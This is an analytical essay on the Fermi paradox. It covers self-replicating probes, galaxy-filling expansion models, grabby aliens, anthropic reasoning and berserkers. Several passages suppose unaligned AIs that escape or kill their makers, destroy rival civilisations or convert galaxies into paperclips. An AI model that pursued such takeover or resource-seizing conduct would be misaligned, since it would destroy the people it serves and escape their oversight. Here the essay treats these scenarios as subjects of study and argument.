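Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies. They assume that future engineers can do anything nature already does and automate any task people can perform. Their plan starts with taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn half of the material into collectors and launch them into orbit. The collectors send energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors. Because the energy supply grows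 exponentially, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

Energy from the swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes need fuel only for braking. The part that copies itself weighs only 30 grams, but the smallest acorn weighs about one gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg consider a 500-tonne replicator based on Freitas's design.

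| Rocket for braking | Speed | Mass of probe with 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

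These times cover sending two probes to every reachable galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because dust would destroy many of the fastest probes. The six hours for fusion rockets give the paper its title. On arrival, a probe would build a new swarm and launch probes directly at the stars of its galaxy, so probes would reach nearly every star within two or three generations of copying.

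The same calculation shows how many galaxies probes could have reached us from by now. If civilisations had started launching them two billion years ago at half the speed of light, the number is about 2.6 million. If they had started five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it is 388 million. An explanation for the silence therefore has to work in all of those galaxies as well as our own.

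The schedule for Mercury looks too optimistic. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, dismantling the planet takes about 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, and nine tenths of that goes into processing the material or is wasted. If all of this turned into heat on Mercury over the last four years of the schedule, the surface would have to reach about 13,000°C to radiate it away. If the surface stayed at 700°C, the work would take more than 100,000 years. That is still a short time for a galaxy, and the swarm may need far less metal. The calculation assumes mirrors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick is more likely.

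They consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the plan. They calculate that about 31 of the fastest probes would have to be sent for one to reach the farthest galaxies, or about 700 trillion if there were ten times as much dust. They also assume that a probe exposes only one square centimetre to the dust, but a 15-tonne probe as dense as water would then have to be 150 kilometres long. Direct flights to the farthest galaxies are therefore much more doubtful than the table suggests. Slower probes could make shorter hops between neighbouring galaxies, but this would take more time and more generations.

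### How few it would take to fill the universe

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, looks at the same question with a deliberately simple model. It has three parameters:

- the spawn rate, meaning how often a galaxy produces a civilisation or machine that starts an expansion
- the speed at which the expansion spreads
- the earliest time at which an expansion can start.

Each expansion grows as a sphere, passes from galaxy to galaxy and permanently prevents new observers from arising where it has been. Kipping calls this an "infection", but the model applies to any expansion with these effects. He also accounts for the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies away from the approaching front.

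Let *X* be the average number of expansions that would have reached a typical galaxy by now, including any that started there. The share of galaxies that at least one has reached is

*f* = 1 − e⁻ˣ.

Half of all galaxies are filled when *X* is 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when *X* is 6.9. Since *X* is proportional to the spawn rate, ten times as many expansions would take the universe from half full to almost full. With a tenth as many as in the half-full case, only 7 per cent of galaxies would be filled.

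The transition also happens quickly, because older expansions keep growing while new ones start. In a non-expanding universe, *X* would grow roughly as the fourth power of the time since expansions first became possible. If such a universe were 4 per cent full, it would be about half full when that time had doubled, and more than 99.99 per cent full when it had quadrupled.

Kipping considers two dates for the earliest start. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, because the small planets found around the star Kepler-444 formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, and Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce technology. He thinks 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang is more realistic, because Kepler-444 is unlikely to have the oldest rocky planets and technology is unlikely to have evolved fastest on Earth.

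| Earliest start after the Big Bang | Speed | Expansions needed to fill half the universe | Expansions needed to fill 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 billion years | 10% of light speed | 1 per 24 quadrillion stars (240,000 galaxies) | 1 per 2.4 quadrillion stars |
| 4.5 billion years | 10% of light speed | 1 per 100 quadrillion stars (1 million galaxies) | 1 per 10 quadrillion stars |
| 4.5 billion years | Almost light speed | 1 per 100 quintillion stars (1 billion galaxies) | 1 per 10 quintillion stars |

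A quadrillion is 10¹⁵ and a quintillion is 10¹⁸. Speed matters so much because the volume an expansion can reach grows with the cube of its speed. At ten times the speed, a thousandth as many expansions can reach the same total volume.

If probes can travel between galaxies, a much smaller share of AIs could expand without one probably having reached our galaxy. Suppose that one star in a billion has produced a successor AI, which would mean 100 in our galaxy. If probes never leave their home galaxy, up to about 7 in every 1,000 AIs could expand and there would still be an even chance that none had filled ours. If probes travel between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the limit falls to one AI in 100 million. At almost the speed of light, it is one in 100 billion. These limits apply whether the other AIs choose to stay at home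 or break down before they can leave.

These limits can also be met if civilisations are rare. If only one star in 10²⁰ produced a successor AI, each AI could expand at a tenth of the speed of light and most galaxies would still be empty. Kipping also discusses how strongly our own existence counts as evidence, which depends on disputed ideas about observer selection effects. His limits apply only to expansions that prevent observers from arising, so machines that leave young worlds alone could be much more common.

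Wiley's estimate of how many self-replicating probes should be in the solar system today depends heavily on the number of civilisations. He assumes that 100,000 to 10 billion societies have existed in our galaxy, counting colonies separately, and that at least a tenth of them launched such probes. Even if each launch reached only one star in a hundred, there should be at least 100 probes here now, and his highest estimate is 100 billion. Anyone who thinks there were never more than a handful of civilisations can reject his assumption about the number of societies, and therefore his conclusion.

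### Would anyone dare to build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that no sensible civilisation would build such probes. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they argued that if the number of probes grew exponentially, the descendants of one probe could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years, so any species clever enough to build one would see the danger.

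Tipler had already suggested that designers could build in safeguards against faulty copies. For example, each probe could calculate a number from its program and start only if the result was correct. Wiley compares the risk of faulty copies to the risk of cancer. The cells of one human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer, whereas filling the galaxy takes only about 100 billion copies.

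The comparison is less reassuring than Wiley thinks, since many people get cancer and nobody knows whether a factory on an asteroid would be as reliable as a cell. If each copy had a one in a trillion chance of a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one among 100 billion copies would be about 10 per cent. A careful civilisation might well refuse to take that risk.

Sagan and Newman's argument is a reason someone might not build self-replicating probes, but every civilisation would have to refuse to build them. So would every AI that had escaped its makers' control, including any that cared only about paperclips and expected the probes to make more paperclips. The argument also assumes that the probes would work extremely well, which supports the premise that machines could spread if someone built them.

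### Would copying errors stop the spread?

Many faults would leave a probe unable to reproduce, but the expansion would continue as long as each probe made more than one working copy on average. If every probe made three copies and 60 per cent of them failed, the average would be 1.2, and the number of probes would still grow.

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes could evolve into predators that feed on the others. Wiley replies that predators would rarely catch up, because the original probes are already moving outwards at top speed and predators also have to stop and build copies. A predator that appeared east of the home star could block the region behind it, but could not stop the probes heading west. Enough predators on all sides could enclose one civilisation's probes, though the probes of several civilisations might together still fill the galaxy. Kipping cites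 a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, which found that predators generally do not reduce the number of probes by much.

Copying errors are a particular problem for machines, but their seriousness depends on how the expansion is designed. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches take two or three, which leaves little opportunity for faults to accumulate or goals to change.

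### Would the expansion leave gaps?

In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed that colonisation might stop by itself. His model, as Wiley describes it, borrows from percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. Each new colony has a one in three chance of wanting to found more colonies, and otherwise it never expands. If too few colonies want to expand, they end up surrounded by colonies that don't, and expansion stops. Even when expansion continues, it leaves pockets that nobody reaches, and Earth could be in one of them.

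Whether the expansion stops depends on how many stars each colony can reach. Landis assumes about five, while Hart's ships can reach 100, so an expansion would probably continue even if only a few percent of colonies wanted to take part. Probes that can cross the galaxy directly have millions of possible targets.

Wiley also changed two of Landis's assumptions. In one simulation colonies sometimes died, and in another they sometimes changed their minds about expanding. In both, the barriers broke down and the expansion could continue, although it could still die out if colonies did not last long enough. If colonies had any chance of changing their minds, the expansion eventually reached every site in the simulation.

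Landis's assumption that most colonies lose interest is plausible for biological settlers, whose children may want different things from their parents. It is less plausible for machines that carry the same program and check it for errors. If an AI wants to expand and is good at protecting its goals, nearly all its colonies should want to expand too. Landis's model could apply to AIs that let each colony choose its own goals, but then some colonies would probably change their minds later, as in Wiley's version.

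Kipping also mentions a 2019 simulation by Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, which includes the movement of the stars and the fact that some planets suit settlers better than others. Models of this kind can reach a steady state in which old settlements die out as fast as new ones appear, and part of the galaxy is always empty. As a simplified example, suppose that a settlement lasts *L* years on average and would take *T* years to found another if everywhere around it were empty. The share of systems that are settled then levels off at

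1 − *T*/*L*.

If *T* is 1 million years and *L* is 2 million, half of the systems are empty at any time, but each system keeps switching between settled and empty. The solar system would have been settled and abandoned more than 1,000 times since it formed, so we would still need to explain why none of the settlers prevented humans from evolving or left anything we have noticed.

Machines would leave fewer gaps than living settlers because, as Kipping notes, the pleasantness of a planet would matter much less to them. If they needed 1,100 years to reach and settle another system and lasted a million years, 99.9 per cent of systems would be occupied. They would leave half the galaxy empty only if they broke down almost as fast as they spread.

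In 2002 Colin McInnes calculated, as Wiley reports, that a population growing by 1 per cent a year would have to expand its sphere of settlement ever faster to avoid crowding. Beyond a radius of 300 light years, its edge would have to move faster than light. If the edge could move at only a more realistic 5 per cent of the speed of light, crowding would become unavoidable at 15 light years. The same limit would apply to any AI whose numbers had to keep growing everywhere at once, but an AI could stop making copies wherever resources ran short and continue at the frontier. McInnes found that a civilisation doing this could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

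### Can machines build machines from rock?

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, thinks the hardest part is turning local rock into a new probe, which most accounts cover in a few words. On Earth, separating metal from ore usually depends on gravity, water or air. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are made in other furnaces. Some of the most ordinary parts depend on whole industries. Nearly all electrical insulation, for example, is plastic made from oil.

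*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) explains that engineers call a system "closed" if it can supply all its own materials and parts and do all its own assembly. Marinko says that an early NASA study aimed for about 90 to 96 per cent closure, with the rest coming from Earth, but that the missing parts include the most difficult ones, such as computer chips and precision bearings. For probes, even 99 per cent would not be enough. A probe could carry chips for its first few descendants, but the expansion would end when the chips ran out.

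Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, is far more optimistic, because engineers are learning to 3D print electric motors and other robot parts from materials found in space. Commenters on Marinko's essay also point out that many asteroids contain the carbon compounds needed for plastics, and that living things already copy themselves from simple ingredients. Life shows that complete closure is possible in principle, but not that a starship could achieve it. Ellery's printed motors are evidence that some parts are easier to make than Marinko fears, though a motor is much simpler than a chip factory.

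Marinko wonders whether a seed able to make everything would be too heavy to launch. An AI that ran a planet's industry could probably launch a very heavy one. At a tenth of the speed of light, a seed of a million tonnes, more than 2,000 times the mass of Freitas's, would have about 4.5 × 10²³ joules of kinetic energy, which is as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a month. Fuel for braking would increase the total several times, but Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm could supply that much energy in less than a second.

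If self-replication between stars were impossible, that would explain the silence without involving AI, because civilisations that kept control of their machines would be confined to their home systems too. Biological settlers would hardly do better, because they would need most of the same industry as well as food and air.

Travel might also be more dangerous than we think. Drake (1985) considers possible unknown hazards, such as centimetre-sized particles between the stars that would destroy a ship moving at a few per cent of the speed of light, but notes that studies of meteors have found no sign of such particles.

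Ageing may be the most serious of Marinko's objections, but it affects travel between galaxies much more than travel between stars. We have no experience of machines working in space for longer than about 50 years. Freitas's probe would take about 51 years to reach Barnard's star, so it would not have to last much longer than the Voyager spacecraft already have before it could start making repairs from local material. Galaxies in Kipping's model are typically about 15 million light years apart, so a journey at a tenth of the speed of light would take 150 million years. If no machine can survive that, Kipping's strictest limits no longer apply. Filling half the galaxies would then take about seven expansions for every ten galaxies, instead of one for every million. In the example with 100 successor AIs in our galaxy, the limit would go back to about 7 in every 1,000.

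## Whether we would see AI that spreads fast or kills its rivals

An expanding AI could exist without being visible to us or having already taken over Earth, contrary to the assumption behind the objection to the AI explanation. It could spread so fast that it would arrive soon after the first light from it, before anybody had time to notice. It could also destroy young civilisations without building anything large enough for us to see.

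### How much warning we would get

Suppose an AI starts at a distance *D* and spreads towards us at speed *v*. Its light reaches us after *D*/*c* years, where *c* is the speed of light, and its machines after *D*/*v* years. We could therefore see it coming for

*D*/*v* − *D*/*c*.

| Speed | Warning from 100,000 light years | Warning from 1 billion light years | Share of visible expansions still on their way |
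|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 900,000 years | 9 billion years | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100,000 years | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 90% | 11,000 years | 110 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 1,000 years | 10 million years | 3% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 1 million years | 0.3% |

The third column does not account for the expansion of the universe. The last column is based on machine expansions that all began at the same time in the past. Light has reached us from those that started within a certain distance, and the machines themselves have reached us from those that started within *v*/*c* times that distance. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a share (*v*/*c*)³ of the expansions we could see should already have arrived, and 1 − (*v*/*c*)³ should still be on their way.

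A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* used this geometry to defend the AI explanation. If every civilisation's AI spread at almost the speed of light, young civilisations would nearly always see an empty sky, whether or not the AIs were aligned. The commenter imagined a tiny seed fired across the galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, with its instructions sent after it by laser, but did not know how the seed would slow down.

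The faster an AI spreads, the harder it is to see coming, but the more likely it is to have arrived already. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, 97 per cent of the expansions whose light could have reached us would be here by now. We would then have to explain why Earth was left alone for long enough to produce us. Part of the answer is an observer selection effect, since we could only have evolved on a planet that machines had not already taken apart.

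Carl Shulman replied that this isn't enough. If civilisations were common and expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would have filled most of the available space long ago. Few new ones could arise after that, so the great majority of civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. The commenter admitted this was worrying but asked whether we really are late.

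### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Shulman said that his reply works whether we attend to the number of observers who see what we see or to their share of all observers. Philosophers have a name for each approach:

- The **self-sampling assumption** (SSA) is that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, meaning the set of observers we count as relevantly like us. It favours universes in which a large share of that class is in our position.
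- The **self-indication assumption** (SIA) is that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all possible observers. It favours universes in which a large number of observers are in our position.

Suppose two possible universes seem equally likely before we consider our own place in them. In the sparse universe, ten civilisations reach our stage and none expands. In the fast universe, 1,000 reach our stage, but expanding AIs soon fill nearly everything, and only two arise as late as we did, in the last regions the AIs haven't reached. Every civilisation in both universes sees an empty sky when it reaches our stage.

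| | Sparse universe | Fast universe | Chance that we are in the sparse universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that arise early | 5 | 998 | |
| Civilisations that arise as late as ours | 5 | 2 | |
| Weight under SSA | 5/10 | 2/1,000 | 99.6% |
| Weight under SIA | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Both assumptions favour the sparse universe, as Shulman said they would, but only because we live at a late date. If we knew only that our sky was empty, SSA would leave the odds even, and SIA would favour the fast universe by 1,000 to 10.

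SIA's result also depends on how full the fast universe is. If 50 of its 1,000 civilisations arose as late as ours, SIA would favour the fast universe by ten to one, while SSA would still favour the sparse one by ten to one. Shulman's reply is therefore strong against an expansion that has filled nearly everything by now, but weaker against one that has filled about half.

Another problem with SSA is that nobody knows which observers belong in the reference class. If it includes the members of civilisations that span galaxies, they should vastly outnumber everyone else, and *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* describes it as strange that we are not among them. This would be much less puzzling if most such civilisations were AIs with no experiences, because those civilisations would contain few observers or none.

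### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that humanity has appeared early compared with most civilisations. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about 2,000 times as long. If evolution has to complete *n* hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than the available time *T*, the chance of completing them all is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. On this model, more than 99 per cent of civilisations should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

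This does not contradict Shulman, because we could be late compared with the first civilisations and still early in the history of the stars. Hanson and colleagues argue that we are early because civilisations like ours face a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent civilisations like ours from arising there. If they will soon occupy most of the universe, any civilisation that finds itself in unoccupied space must have arisen before then.

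The model has three parameters, and each has its own evidence:

- **How steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time.** If Earth's hard steps had to fit into about 5.4 billion years, the gaps between them should average 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 steps, and Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
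- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** Our descendants might become grabby within ten million years, so today's date is roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations start. This holds even if we never become grabby.
- **How fast they expand.** They should control a third to a half of the universe at the average date when a new one starts. If they were slow, we would expect to see huge altered regions in the sky, typically much larger than the full Moon. Since we see none, they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

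With these values, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. About one arises per million galaxies, which at the paper's galaxy density would put their starting points around 800 million light years apart.

All of this still holds if a grabby civilisation is an AI, whether it is carrying out its makers' wishes or has killed them and is turning galaxies into paperclips. Hanson and colleagues say that motives hardly matter, because whatever spreads most will come to hold most of the space.

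For even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, the model's middle estimate requires more than 10,000 quiet civilisations, which never expand, for every grabby one. For one to be active in our galaxy today, the ratio must be more than ten million to one, even if each lasts a million years. An AI that expands after killing its makers counts as grabby, so a galaxy full of civilisations ruined by AI would need nearly all of those AIs to fail or stay at home.

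*Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Kipping's three main criticisms. He says that we don't know whether the hard-steps model is true, and his own 2026 paper cites a forceful challenge to it by Mills and colleagues. He also thinks a simpler explanation for our earliness is that red dwarfs, the small stars that live longest, have no habitable planets. Finally, he objects that no experiment could refute a theory in which the aliens always travel too fast for us to see.

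The point about red dwarfs is the most damaging. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might take many routes, for instance on ocean planets, and that the puzzle would remain unless long-lived stars were almost completely barren. But if no planet stayed habitable for longer than 10 billion years, about the lifetime of the Sun, their own calculation with six hard steps would put us in roughly the first tenth of civilisations, and being that early hardly needs aliens to explain it.

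A deadline does not explain why we don't live around a red dwarf. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) notes that red dwarfs make up about three quarters of all stars and often have Earth-sized planets at suitable distances. A deadline would take away the advantage of their long lives, but they would still outnumber other stars. The Brighter Side's *Red dwarf stars are unlikely to host planets with advanced life* reports that Kipping tested a universal cutoff date for life and found that it fitted worse than a limit on which stars are suitable.

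The objection that nobody could refute the model is less convincing. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) says the grabby aliens hypothesis has the advantage that a search of distant galaxies could in principle confirm it. Such a search would be more likely to succeed if the civilisations expanded at 60 per cent of the speed of light than at 99 per cent. If they altered their regions only slightly, Hanson and colleagues expect astronomers to find long circular arcs in the sky at the edges of those regions. Ivliev, however, questions whether expanding machines would be noticeable at all. If they were not, the model would limit how many there can be but not how they look.

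The statistics are also disputed. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and could not reproduce the inference from our earliness to grabby aliens in our future, which he says implicitly relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Hanson praises the analysis but defends the original claim in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on Overcoming Bias.

### Olson's expanding civilisations

The physicist S. Jay Olson had worked on a similar scenario since 2015. In his models, civilisations appear at random places, at a rate that roughly follows the formation of Earth-like planets after a delay of several billion years for evolution. Each then expands in all directions at close to the highest speed technology allows. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) shows that we might see none of them even if they already occupied a substantial part of the universe.

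In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) estimates how many expanding civilisations we should expect to see if we accept the self-indication assumption (SIA). He starts by treating every order of magnitude for their rate of appearance as equally likely. SIA then favours higher rates, because more expanding civilisations would mean more civilisations at our stage. But if expanding civilisations were too common, they would have left no empty places where we could have arisen. The two effects balance at the rate where, on average, one expansion would have reached a place like ours by now.

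The geometry then gives the number still on their way. With *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, we should expect to see

1/*v*³ − 1

expanding civilisations, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *v*³. At half the speed of light, we should expect seven and have an 87.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 90 per cent, we should expect 0.37 and have a 27 per cent chance. An empty sky is therefore quite a surprise if expansion is slow, but not if it is fast.

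Based on his model, Olson would still expect expanding civilisations to fill about 95 per cent of the universe eventually, even if a perfect search found nobody today, assuming expansion at half the speed of light is possible. As in the grabby aliens model, these civilisations could just as well be misaligned AIs, since Olson describes them only as seeking as many resources as possible, which he thinks would help with almost any final goal.

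Olson considers several ways the prediction could fail. Expansion between galaxies might be impossible, or civilisations might expand secretly to avoid influencing potential competitors. But he thinks SIA is the most doubtful assumption. In one thought experiment, two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies vastly more observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA will strongly favour that theory, and will keep favouring it even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Olson's result is suspicious for a similar reason, because it barely depends on the history of the universe or on his initial uncertainty.

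### First in, last out

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that the first life able to travel between stars destroys all its competitors as it expands. It may do this unintentionally, just as a construction crew can destroy an anthill without noticing because it has no reason to protect the ants. Berezin counts AIs that rebelled against their makers as life for this purpose, and says that a single one could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

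In that case, we exist because nobody came before us. Berezin thinks we are the first and will probably be the last. We, or our machines, would then be the ones who destroy everyone else, a future he calls even worse than extinction.

The selection effect explains why any civilisation that looks for others finds that it is the first, but not why the first took so long to appear. Suppose that for the past 5 billion years our galaxy had produced an expanding civilisation every 100 million years on average. The first would typically have appeared after about 100 million years, and the chance that none had appeared by now would be e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the average were one every 5 billion years, that chance would be 37 per cent. Berezin's explanation therefore works well only if expanding civilisations are rare, and their rarity would already explain most of why we see no others.

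### Berserkers

Machines that deliberately kill their rivals could keep a galaxy silent even if civilisations are common. The physicist David Brin discussed such machines, known as berserkers, in a 1983 review of explanations for what he called the Great Silence. Centauri Dreams points out that the builders might not have meant any harm, since errors could accumulate in the programs of peaceful scouts until some of their descendants destroyed worlds.

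Life has existed on Earth for more than 3.5 billion years, so any berserkers would have had to spare the planet for a very long time, even though sterilising it early would have been the easiest way to prevent rivals. We could only have evolved on a planet that berserkers missed, which helps to explain why we find ourselves on one, but if they missed few planets, there would be few civilisations like ours.

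Alternatively, berserkers might ignore life and attack only when they detect technology. If they react to radio, our survival so far is only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose we became detectable in 1960 and a berserker 6 light years away travels at a tenth of the speed of light. Our signals would take 6 years to reach it, and it would then need 60 years to get here, so it would arrive about now. Even if berserkers travelled at almost the speed of light, we could rule out only those within about 33 light years.

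A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested a scenario called "The Berzerker's Garden", in which an old civilisation that wanted to preserve life has buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet in the galaxy, including Earth. The outposts attack only when a civilisation becomes willing and able to consume the galaxy. If that is right, the danger would come when we, or an AI we had built, were ready to launch self-replicating probes.

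Shulman's argument about our late date doesn't count against this version, because planets are never filled up and civilisations can keep arising under an empty sky. SIA would favour it, since it allows many civilisations at our stage. But it explains the silence by assuming, without independent evidence, that there are machines that stay hidden, stay on guard for billions of years and never let anyone through.

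It is also unclear why berserkers would leave the stars they guard unused, since Hanson argued that settling those stars would make them stronger. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that if travel between galaxies is practical, and machines can rebuild intelligent beings from data, any civilisation that thinks rivals could arise has to colonise every planet it can reach as a defence. A berserker with that strategy would have occupied Earth long before there was anyone here to attack. The garden therefore requires an AI whose values or orders lead it to protect wild planets despite the risk that rivals might evolve there.

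### What the silence implies for AI on Earth

Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* that if we accept SIA, much of the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. Suppose a region contains a trillion planets and produces one expanding civilisation. In one world, only one planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation goes on to expand. In another, a billion planets reach our stage and all but one fail later. The second world contains a billion times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by a billion. Even someone who had given it a one in a million chance would become almost certain that we will fail.

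Grace's undergraduate thesis, summarised in *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, finds that SSA can also make large future filters more likely. If the reference class includes our successors, people at our stage make up a larger share of it in a universe where most civilisations soon fail, because fewer successors exist there. SSA has no such effect if the class ends with us.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so we should count only the observers who could find themselves at our date. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) use a version of Olson's model to count only civilisations that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang in a region nobody has taken, and they still get the pessimistic result.

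They let two quantities vary: the chance *q* that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand between galaxies, and the speed *v* at which it would do so. Under SIA, if we are very uncertain how often civilisations reach our stage, we should divide our prior probability for each value of *q* by *q*, and for each value of *v* by *v*³, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Low values become more probable because they leave room for more civilisations like ours.

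For example, suppose we think *q* is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After the adjustment, the lower value is 100 times as likely as the higher one. The effect on speed is even stronger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures and can't decide whether the maximum speed is 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the speed of light. SIA makes the lower speed 729 times as likely as the higher one, which gives it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

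A perfect search that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the adjustment to *v*, because slow expansion should have left many of them in view. It would not affect the adjustment to *q*, which only a successful expansion of our own would reverse, and that would come too late to serve as a warning. Olson and Ord suggest an earlier test. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, this would count against their use of SIA and therefore against the pessimism about *q*.

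They conclude that every independent cause of failure that all civilisations face becomes more likely, including causes of extinction. But *q* is the chance of expansion, and an AI that killed us and then spread between galaxies would count as expansion. Their argument therefore makes an AI that wrecks its civilisation and then breaks down more likely, and an AI that conquers the universe less likely, which is a stronger form of Lewis's trade-off. The summary of Grace's thesis comes with a similar comment, that SIA makes AI less of a concern relative to other dangers.

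Kipping reaches a less gloomy result with SIA because he keeps the share of civilisations that start an expansion fixed. With *X* again the average number of expansions that would have reached a galaxy, the number of civilisations like ours is proportional to

*X* × e⁻ˣ.

The number of civilisations like ours is highest when *X* is 1 and expansions have filled about 63 per cent of galaxies. There would be about 37 times fewer than at this peak if *X* were 0.01, and about 800 times fewer if *X* were 10. If all we know is that we exist in an unfilled region, we can infer very little from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), since even an almost full universe would have some gaps.

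Olson and Ord's model also settles at an average of one expansion per place. They reach a pessimistic conclusion because they allow *q* to fall, so the same number of expansions is compatible with many more civilisations at our stage. Whether the silence is bad news under SIA therefore depends on how uncertain we were about *q* beforehand. Someone with strong independent reasons to think that at least one civilisation in ten expands could lower that estimate only slightly.

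Kipping also uses SIA to argue that something like these expansions probably happens. Without them, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which the silence seems to contradict. He admits that other things could limit the number of observers. When he weights universes by how many observers they have and how long those observers last, the rough result favours universes that fill up quickly, which would mean that ours will fill soon. He warns that the calculation is incomplete because it leaves out the lifetimes of stars and civilisations.

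SIA may also undermine its own prediction of doom, because a civilisation that survived and filled many galaxies could run detailed computer simulations of civilisations like ours. In the example with a trillion planets, one civilisation expands in each of the two worlds. If it runs a trillion simulations in each world, the first world contains about 1,000 billion civilisations in our position, real or simulated, and the second about 1,001 billion. SIA would then hardly favour the second world, and would imply that we are almost certainly in a simulation. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook included simulations in his version of the model, and SIA no longer implied doom.

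If we are living in a simulation, we lose the reason to think that most civilisations outside simulations fail. This is only partly reassuring, because our own civilisation might still end early. Simulating a civilisation up to our stage would take far less computation than simulating one that spreads across a galaxy.

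## What a galaxy held by unaligned AI would look like

If an unaligned AI has taken over a galaxy, what it has built depends on its goal, whether it is still a single agent, and how much of the galaxy it can use. The result could range from a galaxy with no stars left to one in which an astronomer would notice nothing unusual.

### A galaxy of paperclips

The simplest case is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with no rivals and no upper limit on its goal. The stars in our galaxy have a total mass of about 60 billion Suns, or 1.2 × 10⁴¹ kilograms. If a thousandth of that is iron and a clip weighs one gram, the AI can make about 10⁴¹ clips.

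A paperclip-maximizing AI would probably start with planets and asteroids, where iron is easy to reach, but they hold very little of the total. The Earth is about a third iron, yet the Sun contains roughly 1,000 times as much iron as the Earth does. To extract it, the AI would have to lift the Sun's gas away against the Sun's gravity, which takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years. The AI might also make new iron. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases energy, so an AI that learned to do this outside the core of a giant star could turn nearly all the gas into iron and make almost 1,000 times as many paperclips as it could from the existing iron alone.

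For most of its history, though, such a galaxy would contain few paperclips, because the AI could make far more of them later by building machinery first. A tonne of iron makes a million clips today. If the AI instead turns that iron into machinery that doubles every century, it has about 1,000 tonnes after 1,000 years, enough for a billion clips. The AI gains by waiting as long as there is unclaimed matter within reach.

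The same reasoning applies to other galaxies. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out how a civilisation should use its resources to settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible. If it could convert mass perfectly into energy, turned a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and used the rest to launch them, the probes would travel at

√(1 − *f*²)

times the speed of light. With 60 per cent of the matter in probes, that is 80 per cent of the speed of light. Sandberg finds that it pays to settle nearby systems slowly at first and use their resources to send fast probes to distant targets. Even launching at once can be a mistake. On a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a design that flies one part in a billion faster makes up for a year's delay.

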